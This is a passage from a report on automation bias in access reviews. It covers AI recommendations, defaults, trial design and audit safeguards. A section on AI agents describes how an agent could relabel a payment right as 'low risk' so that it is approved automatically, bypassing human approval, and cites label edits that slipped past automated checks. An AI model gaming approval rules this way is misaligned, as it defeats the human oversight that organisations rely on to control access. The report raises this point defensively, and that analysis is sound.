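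*AI Watchdog* cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing methods did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients.

### How access reviews differ

Access reviews differ from these tasks in ways that could make over-reliance either more or less likely.

| | Phishing trial | Medical trials | Access reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% of emails malicious | Every case needs a diagnosis | Perhaps a fifth excessive, but widely variable |
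| What the person knows | How to investigate an email | Medicine, plus the facts of the case | The employee's work, but often not the permission |
| Feedback on errors | None reported | None reported | Complaints about wrongful removals, silence about wrongful approvals |
| Number of items | 25 | Up to 6 in the ChatGPT trials, 50 in the mammography experiment | About 84 on average in the European campaign |
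| Personal stakes | Bonus for speed and accuracy | No real patient at risk | Removals cause trouble, approvals seldom do |

The size of the effects almost certainly does not transfer, because managers already approve nearly everything. Without advice, the security analysts marked 35% of the harmless emails as malicious, so a false all-clear could make them much less suspicious. If managers catch only about 5% of excessive entitlements, as the specialists' base rate implies for the European campaign, wrong "keep" recommendations can lower that rate by at most five percentage points. The danger is greater for managers who already review carefully.

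Recommendations to remove access could change much more. If managers who would keep every entitlement when unaided responded to "remove" as CORA's physicians did when contradicted, they would accept 64% of the right recommendations and 35% of the wrong ones. Using the hypothetical detector from earlier on 10,000 entitlements, 2,000 of them excessive, they would remove about 900 of the excessive entitlements and about 280 of the 8,000 that people need.

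That would be a great improvement on the European campaign, but physicians in a trial lose nothing by changing their minds. In the cost example, a manager gains from removing access only when more than 92% certain, and at this base rate the detector's flags are right only 64% of the time. Under-reliance on "remove" recommendations may be a bigger problem than over-reliance.

This tendency would probably grow over time, since managers hear about wrongful removals but seldom about wrongful approvals. After a few campaigns, the software's "keep" recommendations will seem to have a perfect record, like the first ten suggestions in the mammography experiment. The analysts' habit of checking alarms and trusting all-clears is therefore likely to appear in access reviews too, though the figures may differ.

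The findings on explanations probably apply to access reviews too, but the effect depends on what the explanation is about. A manager knows the employees' work well and can challenge a reason based on it, as the child protection workers seem to have done with wrong scores. The same manager knows less about what "FIN_AP_07" permits, so is more like the inexperienced radiologists and will tend to accept the software's explanation of it.

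The benefit of answering before seeing the recommendation is the least likely to transfer to access reviews. Managers who approve by default would mostly record "keep" as their first answer, which would take time without making them think. They might then feel committed to that answer when the software recommends removal.

The effort of disagreeing matters more when lists are long. In the earlier experiment with tables of emissions data, the 2,784 participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra work, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In an access review, overruling a wrong "keep" recommendation takes more work than accepting it if a rejection needs a note or starts a second check.

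A flag also creates a record, which may change the stakes for the manager. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, doctors said the legal risk made it hard not to follow up anything the AI had marked. Many also assumed the software had been tuned to miss very little, and worried little about what it left unmarked. A manager who keeps a flagged entitlement may likewise have to explain that decision after a security incident, but is unlikely to be asked about one the software never flagged.

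## Putting recommendations into a review and testing them

An organisation that adds recommendations to a review has to decide which items get one, how strongly to promote it on the screen, whether managers must give a reason for disagreeing and what happens if they never answer. Of these choices, researchers have tested only the use of a preselected answer in an access review. For the rest, an organisation has to rely on experiments in other fields, judgement or a trial of its own.

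### Which items get advice

Software doesn't have to make a recommendation for every item. Baumer and colleagues suggest preselecting approval for harmless access, such as utility software, and removal for critical access, such as servers. They didn't test this, and preselecting removal would be wrong for most server administrators, who need their critical access. It seems better to recommend removal only when something suggests that the person no longer needs the access, and to use sensitivity to decide which items managers should review most carefully.

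According to SailPoint's *Using Automatic Approvals*, the software can mark every item with a favourable recommendation as approved and move it from the "Open" tab to the "Review" tab. The manager still has to sign off on these items and can reverse any approval before doing so.

In the phishing trial, analysts missed nearly half of the threats that the software had wrongly cleared, which is a reason for caution. In the earlier example with a 20% base rate, the hypothetical detector left 7,800 entitlements unflagged, 600 of them excessive. If the software approved everything it hadn't flagged, managers would have far less to read, but those 600 excessive entitlements would be approved and placed in a tab of finished work.

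One safeguard is to leave a random 5% of the favourable items in the open list with no recommendation. That would be 390 items, about 30 of them excessive. Managers would have to decide on these unaided, and a later check of the same items would show how much excessive access was being approved automatically.

### Warning, suggestion or default

The mildest form of advice is a warning that states a fact, such as "moved to procurement in January", without suggesting an answer. The strongest is a preselected answer. The experiment with students offers little support for preselecting the same answer for every item, and nobody seems to have tested choosing a default for each item separately in an access review.

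At the prices in the earlier cost example, a ten-minute check is worthwhile when the chance that an entitlement is excessive is between 5% and 95%. A default discourages checking, so it makes sense only outside that range. Within the range, a warning that raises a question the manager can answer is more useful. This rule of thumb works only if the software's probabilities are accurate, which an organisation can't assume without testing them.

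Whether to show advice before or after the manager answers is harder to settle. Evidence from other fields is mixed, and managers who approve by default would mostly commit themselves to "keep" if they answered first.

A second reviewer can give a more independent answer. Microsoft lets administrators run a review in two or three stages and hide earlier decisions from later reviewers, but hiding them may achieve little if only approved people reach the next stage. In one of Microsoft's examples, users first say whether they still need an exception to a policy, then their managers decide, and then the owners. Earlier decisions are hidden, but each manager can tell that everyone on the list said they still need the exception.

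### When to require a reason

Administrators of Microsoft's access reviews can require a reason for every approval or denial. That makes both more work, and managers already avoid removing access. In the experiment with emissions tables, people corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when correcting took extra effort. This result supports asking for a reason only when a manager keeps a flagged item, but nobody has tested that in an access review.

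Requiring managers to give a reason is also weak evidence that they thought about the decision if the software writes the reason for them. Oracle's *Security Briefings Recommend Certification Actions* describes a review tool that recommends keeping or removing a role and supplies a comment justifying the decision. Managers who agree can submit that comment, write their own or press a button to have AI write a longer one. The longer comment cites factors on both sides but is worded to support the recommended action.

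A manager who disagrees has to close the briefing and choose the other action in the worksheet. Agreeing therefore takes less work and leaves a more polished record. An auditor who reads the comment learns what the software found, but not whether the manager considered it.

It is better to ask the manager for information the software doesn't have, such as which current task requires the access. The record should also show who or what wrote the answer.

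### When nobody answers

Microsoft lets administrators choose what happens when no reviewer has assessed a person by the deadline: the software can leave the person's access unchanged, remove it, approve it, or follow its own recommendation. If the administrator has also turned on automatic application, the software carries out the result without anyone confirming it.

The European campaign ended with 3,461 undecided items. The table shows the result of applying each setting to them, assuming that 20% were excessive and that the recommendations came from the hypothetical detector, which flags 70% of excessive entitlements and 10% of justified ones. As in the cost example, each mistake costs the organisation $200 and each check costs $10.

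| What happens to unanswered items | Needed access removed | Excessive access kept | Cost to the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change, or approve | 0 | 692 | $138,000 |
| Remove | 2,769 | 0 | $554,000 |
| Take recommendations | 277 | 208 | $97,000 |
| Somebody else checks them all | 0 | 0 | $35,000 |

Taking the recommendations is the best automatic setting here, but it wouldn't be at a lower base rate. If only 5% of the items were excessive, it would cost about $76,000, compared with $35,000 for leaving all access unchanged.

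Real recommendations can also fail when managers don't respond, which is when they matter most. During the summer holidays, managers may miss a review because they are away, and employees may look inactive under Microsoft's 30-day rule for the same reason. Microsoft warns that, with automatic application turned on, choosing either removal or recommendations as the default for missing responses could revoke all access to a resource.

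When a reviewer doesn't respond, "no change" is a more accurate setting than automatic approval. Both leave the access in place, but an automatic approval makes it look as if somebody had decided, and software that learns from earlier decisions may count it in favour of the access next time. PCI DSS also calls for management to acknowledge that access remains appropriate, and a missing response can hardly count as an acknowledgement.

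A setting that removes access when a manager doesn't respond would turn missing answers into bulk approvals. For the manager in the cost example, ignoring a list of 40 items would cost $1,800, while approving them all unread would cost $50.

It is better to pass unanswered items to someone else. Microsoft lets administrators do this by adding a second review stage that covers only the people nobody reviewed. Its fallback reviewers don't serve this purpose, because they step in only when an employee has no recorded manager or a group has no owner. Administrators can instead send the second stage the people whom the first reviewer marked "Don't know". According to Microsoft, that answer lets the person keep their access and is recorded in the audit log, so a manager can admit ignorance without approving anything.

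Urgent removals need a separate process. Microsoft applies decisions only after the review's end date, so a dangerous access right that a manager rejects on the first day of a ten-day review stays in place for the other nine.

### Removing stale access without asking

Some access may not be worth a manager's time. Suppose an employee hasn't used their right to edit an old project page for 13 months, and the right is 90% likely to be excessive. A wrongful approval would cost the organisation $20, and a wrongful removal would cost the same because the employee can restore the right in minutes.

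- Keeping it costs 0.9 × $20 = $18 on average.
- Asking the manager costs $10.
- Removing it without asking costs 0.1 × $20 = $2.

Restoring access quickly matters more here than having an accurate signal. If a wrongful removal cost $200, removing the access right without asking would cost $20 on average and would be the worst choice.

Removing low-risk access does little for security, but it shortens the review lists, which leaves managers more time for the access that could do serious harm.

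The rule for spotting stale access still has to suit the resource. Office 365 IT Pros calls sign-in inactivity a "blunt instrument" because guests in a Microsoft 365 group can take part in discussions by email without signing in. A rule based on sign-ins would remove some guests who were still contributing.

Microsoft's settings include two sensible precautions. The filter for inactive users skips accounts newer than the chosen period, so nobody loses access before they have had a chance to use it. In reviews limited to guests, administrators can block a rejected guest from signing in for 30 days before the software deletes the account, which gives them time to reverse a mistake.

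An organisation could warn employees before removing their access, and exclude emergency accounts and rights that people use only at year-end. It could then count how many people ask for their access back. If none of the first 300 removals leads to a request, the true rate of requests is probably below 1%, provided the organisation has waited long enough for people to notice what they lost.

No published trial seems to have measured this kind of removal. The argument for it depends on costs, which each organisation can estimate for itself.

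### AI agents as reviewers

Microsoft presented its Access Review Agent as a fix for reviews that had become a "checkbox exercise", but withdrew the preview without publishing any measurement of reviewers' decisions. The withdrawal therefore doesn't show that agents make reviews worse.

When managers submitted decisions in the agent's chat, Microsoft recorded those decisions under the managers' own identities. A manager who had questioned every recommendation and one who had agreed to them all would both appear as the person who decided. This matters for any successor to the agent, because an auditor would need the recommendations and, ideally, the conversation to tell the two apart.

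Industry advice in 2026 favours a limited role for agents. NHIMG, a group that covers the security of software identities, argues in an analysis of a vendor's article that agents should gather evidence, rank items and draft recommendations, while people approve high-risk access. It says agents should take only safe steps on their own, such as opening a ticket or asking someone for confirmation. This is opinion without measurements, but it has a sound basis, because managers can check facts an agent has gathered more easily than conclusions it has reached.

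An agent could also ask Maria which of her rights she still uses, which isn't possible with a fixed score. Her answer would need confirmation, since she may want to keep them all.

Requiring a human to give final approval is not enough if an agent can change what reaches the human. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, study this problem in dataspaces, where organisations share data under machine-readable contracts. They argue that an agent may draft the rules that bind agents, but only a person should be able to put those rules into force.

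They tested 90 edits to one such contract. Six changed only a data field's sensitivity label. Each of the six changed who could obtain what, although the wording of the rules stayed the same. An automatic check of the wording let them all through.

Access reviews have a similar weak point. If the organisation's settings approve low-risk access automatically, an agent that can relabel Maria's payment right as "low risk" can get it approved without approving it directly. People should therefore approve changes to risk labels as carefully as they approve access.

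Lee and Lee also propose a limit on how many flagged changes one person may approve in a given period. Anything above the limit waits in a queue whose length everyone can see. They claim only that this makes overload visible, not that it cures fatigue. In an access review, the same limit would lead to a visible backlog instead of a hidden decline in care, though the organisation might then miss its deadline.

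### Reviewing the access of AI agents

AI agents also have access that somebody has to review. Microsoft requires each agent identity in its Entra service to have at least one human sponsor, who represents the business and is accountable for the agent's purpose, its access reviews and the decision whether to keep the agent. A separate owner handles the technical setup. This resembles the division between line managers and system owners, because the sponsor knows what the agent is for but may not know what its permissions allow.

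If a sponsor leaves, the software passes the role to the sponsor's manager, according to Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization*. This ensures that someone is always responsible for each agent. But the new sponsor may never have heard of the agent, and has strong reason to approve whatever access it already has.

Expiry dates help with this. Agents can receive access in packages that lapse unless the sponsor requests an extension, which needs fresh approval. Because access ends by default, status quo bias should do less damage. Nobody seems to have tested this, and sponsors could fall into the habit of extending everything.

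Several of the usual risk signals work badly for agents. An agent that runs every hour never looks inactive, even if it uses only one of its ten permissions. Agents created from the same template inherit the same permissions, as Microsoft explains, so a surplus permission in the template won't look rare among those agents. Comparing the permissions each agent has used with a written description of its task would be more informative.

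Agents can also request access packages for themselves. If an organisation uses another agent to prepare reviews, the evidence for keeping access shouldn't come only from the agent that requested it.

### Who is responsible for a recommendation

Baumer and colleagues argue that access reviews can place responsibility on the wrong people in two ways. Without advice, managers are fully responsible for their choices, even though there may be too many for anyone to understand. With defaults, overwhelmed managers may stop thinking and accept what the software selected, in which case whoever chose the defaults shares responsibility for the result.

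This argument is ethical, not legal, but it has practical consequences. Managers can reasonably answer for what they know, such as whether Maria still works in accounts payable, but not for a threshold they didn't set or an error rate they have never seen. Someone else should be responsible for the recommendation settings and report how often the recommendations are wrong.

That person should not also be judged on how many reviews finish on time, because lowering the threshold for automatic approval improves that number immediately, while the damage may not appear for years.

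### What auditors and regulators say

Four of the ten specialists had doubts about whether preselected answers were compliant. No regulator or audit body seems to have settled the question, so an organisation should ask its own auditor before the campaign begins.

The closest guidance comes from COSO, a committee of five accounting and auditing associations whose framework many companies use to assess their financial controls. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) distinguishes relying on AI from being assisted by it. A company relies on AI if it uses the output as part of the evidence that a control over financial reporting works.

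In COSO's example, AI matches accounting entries to documents and a manager approves the entries. If the manager uses only the AI's output, the company is relying on it, but not if the manager repeats the matching for all the entries or a sample and records this.

By analogy, a manager relies on the software when they sign off a tab of automatically approved access without looking, but not when they check the items, or a sample of them, against what their staff do. When a company relies on AI, COSO expects it to keep the configuration and model version, explain how it chose any sample, show how it resolved exceptions and retain enough evidence to support the control. COSO also advises separating the people who configure the AI from those who approve its output.

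COSO's guidance is for generative AI and is not law. COSO says the principles often apply to other AI too, but it excludes simple rule-based automation, so the guidance probably doesn't cover a rule such as "recommend removal after 30 days without a sign-in".

Review software can supply part of this evidence. SailPoint's reports can show each recommendation, its reasons and timestamp, and whether the manager accepted an automatic decision, but not whether the manager read the recommendation. The accounting firm EY, which sells services in this area, describes the same gap. It says that many organisations control the final output but can't consistently document how AI output and human review led to it.

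Under UK data protection law, a decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it, according to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator. The ICO says that this involvement must be active and not a token gesture. Extra safeguards apply when a solely automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Losing an unused right to edit a project page is unlikely to have such an effect, but being locked out of all one's work might.

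According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision Making Guidance*, the draft excludes systems that only apply rules a human has already set, so a rule that removes access after 13 months of disuse may be exempt. The exclusion is harder to apply to a score produced by a machine learning model.

The EU AI Act's provision on automation bias usually won't apply to access reviews. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output. Access reviews are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so software that only recommends keeping or removing permissions normally falls outside the article. The article could apply if an employer also used the software to monitor and evaluate employees' performance or behavior, which is on the list.

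### A trial inside a live campaign

An organisation can test whether advice helps by giving it to a random half of its reviewers. It should randomise reviewers rather than items, because a manager who sees flags on some items may check the others less carefully. Sorting reviewers by department and list length before randomising helps make the two groups comparable. All reviewers should stay in their assigned group, even if they never finish, because advice may affect who finishes.

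Some of the items must have answers that the organisation already knows. It can then compare the groups on four measures:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Catch rate | Share of known-excessive items that managers remove |
| Wrongful removals | Share of known-needed items that managers remove |
| Time | Minutes for which the list is open and in use |
| Effect of wrong advice | How often managers follow wrong advice, minus how often managers without advice give the same answer |

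The subtraction in the last row is essential because managers who keep 95% of excessive access when unaided will appear to agree with 95% of wrong "keep" recommendations even if they never read them. Only agreement above that rate shows that the advice misled them.

The organisation should also report the catch rate separately for items that the software flagged and items that it missed. Suppose managers catch 50% of excessive access without advice. With advice, they catch 72% of what the software flags and 32% of what it misses. If it flags 70% of excessive access, the overall catch rate is:

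0.7 × 72% + 0.3 × 32% = 60%

The advice has raised the overall rate by ten percentage points, but that average doesn't show that managers have become much worse at finding what the software misses.

For the same reason, the test has to include the right share of items that the software misses. If the organisation finds its known-excessive items by checking only what the software has flagged, the advice will look perfect.

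### How many items and reviewers

The number of test items depends on the size of the improvement that the organisation wants to detect. For catch rates *p*₁ without advice and *p*₂ with it, the usual approximation is:

items per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a rise from 50% to 60%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01, or about 384 known-excessive items per group. A slightly more exact version gives about 390.

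That would be enough if each reviewer judged only one of them. Decisions by the same person tend to be alike, so several from one reviewer tell you less than the same number from different people. To allow for this, multiply the total by:

1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

Here *m* is the number of test items per reviewer and *r* is the correlation between one reviewer's decisions. If *r* is 0.2, which is only an assumption, the trial needs roughly these numbers:

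| Test items per reviewer | Items per group | Reviewers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 390 | 390 |
| 5 | 700 | 140 |
| 10 | 1,090 | 110 |
| 20 | 1,870 | 94 |

Giving each reviewer more test items soon stops helping. Even with unlimited items, the trial would need about 78 reviewers per group. The European campaign, with 855 reviewers, was easily large enough. A company with 100 reviewers and ten test items each could reliably detect only a rise of about 15 percentage points or more, so it might have to combine several campaigns.

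A starting catch rate of 50% may be optimistic. If managers catch only 5% without advice, detecting a rise to 10% takes about 430 items per group before the adjustment.

Wrongful removals are rarer, so detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes more items, about 2,300 needed entitlements per group, again before the adjustment. The organisation doesn't have to plant these, because a campaign already contains thousands of ordinary items, and removals are usually few enough for a second person to check every one.

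The organisation should decide beforehand what result would justify using the advice. Suppose the trial finds that the catch rate rises from 50% to 60% and wrongful removals rise from 1% to 2%. Among 10,000 entitlements, at $200 per mistake and leaving time aside, the benefit depends on the base rate:

| | Base rate 20% | Base rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Extra excessive entitlements removed | 200 | 50 |
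| Extra needed entitlements removed | 80 | 95 |
| Net benefit | $24,000 | −$9,000 |

The same effect on managers would be worth paying for in one system and harmful in another.

### Where the test items come from

The most realistic test items are real entitlements that someone has checked in advance. A trial with two groups and five excessive entitlements per reviewer would need 1,400 excessive entitlements. If 20% of entitlements are excessive, finding that many would mean checking about 7,000, which would take nearly 1,200 hours at ten minutes each. The organisation would also have to leave access in place that it knew was excessive, which would be hard to defend if somebody misused it during the trial.

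A safer method is to list access that the organisation has already removed. Suppose the finance system's owner confirmed last month that Maria didn't need her payment right and withdrew it. The right could appear on her manager's list as if she still had it. If he approves it, her access doesn't change, because the right has already been withdrawn. An organisation should never grant surplus access to create a test.

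Past removals may be scarce. The European campaign produced only 887, and reviewers might recognise the ones they had made themselves. A company may therefore need to collect suitable cases over several quarters, preferably from clean-ups the reviewers took no part in.

Testing how reviewers respond to wrong advice is more delicate. The software's own mistakes make the best test cases, if the organisation can find enough of them. Otherwise it has to plant some, as Bono did in the phishing trial. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its guidance on auditing AI, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an option for making sure that human reviewers' input is meaningful. This is a precedent for planting errors, but a financial auditor may not accept them in an access review.

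### Protecting the audit record

An access review serves as evidence because its list is supposed to match the system. A planted line makes the list wrong, and a manager who approves that line has formally confirmed access that nobody holds. If the review software can grant and remove access, it might restore the right or report a removal that it can't complete.

These risks are manageable if the organisation prepares for them:

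- It agrees the method with internal audit and the outside auditor in advance, and starts with a campaign that doesn't serve as audit evidence.
- Someone outside the team that runs the campaign keeps a dated register of every planted item and every false recommendation.
- The software holds back all decisions on planted items, and all removals that follow false advice, so that they can't change anyone's access.
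- Before final sign-off, staff take out the planted items, compare the remaining list with the system and keep both versions.
- Nobody uses decisions on planted items to train the recommendation software.

Managers should know that some campaigns contain test items, though not which ones. This may make them more careful, so both groups' catch rates may be too high, but the comparison remains fair because both groups receive the same notice. The organisation should use the results to judge the review, not to punish individuals. Managers who could be punished for missing test items have a reason to remove anything that looks like one, including access that people need.

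### Warning signs after launch

A successful trial shows how managers respond to the software in its first campaign, before they have had time to get used to it. The organisation can keep a small random group of reviewers without advice in later campaigns and continue to include a few test items. Some changes then deserve a closer look:

| Warning sign | Possible explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
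| Managers follow wrong advice almost as often as right advice | They have stopped judging the advice | Show the facts without a conclusion for a while |
| The catch rate falls on items the software doesn't flag | They treat a missing flag as approval | Put a random sample of unflagged items back in the open list |
| Managers almost never reverse an automatic approval | The software is accurate, or nobody reads the tab | Check a random sample of the approvals |
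| Most written reasons repeat the software's wording | The comment field records no independent thought | Ask which current task requires the access |
| More lists go unanswered | Managers expect the software to decide for them | Send unanswered items to a second reviewer |
| More people ask for access back | The advice has become worse, or managers follow it too readily | Compare the removals with the advice given |

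None of these signs is conclusive by itself. In the earlier example, 600 of the 7,800 unflagged entitlements were excessive. If the software had approved all 7,800 and managers had reversed only 20, at least 580 mistakes would have remained. But if a clean-up had already removed nearly all the excess, 20 reversals might be about right. Reviewers could tell which case they were in by checking a sample of the approvals.

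Vendor updates can also change the software. COSO recommends testing AI again after an update and deciding in advance which results would make the organisation return to an earlier version. For recommendations, this means running the new version on the known items before any manager sees its advice. If it misses more excessive access than the old version did, the organisation can delay the update or turn off automatic approvals until the vendor fixes the new version.
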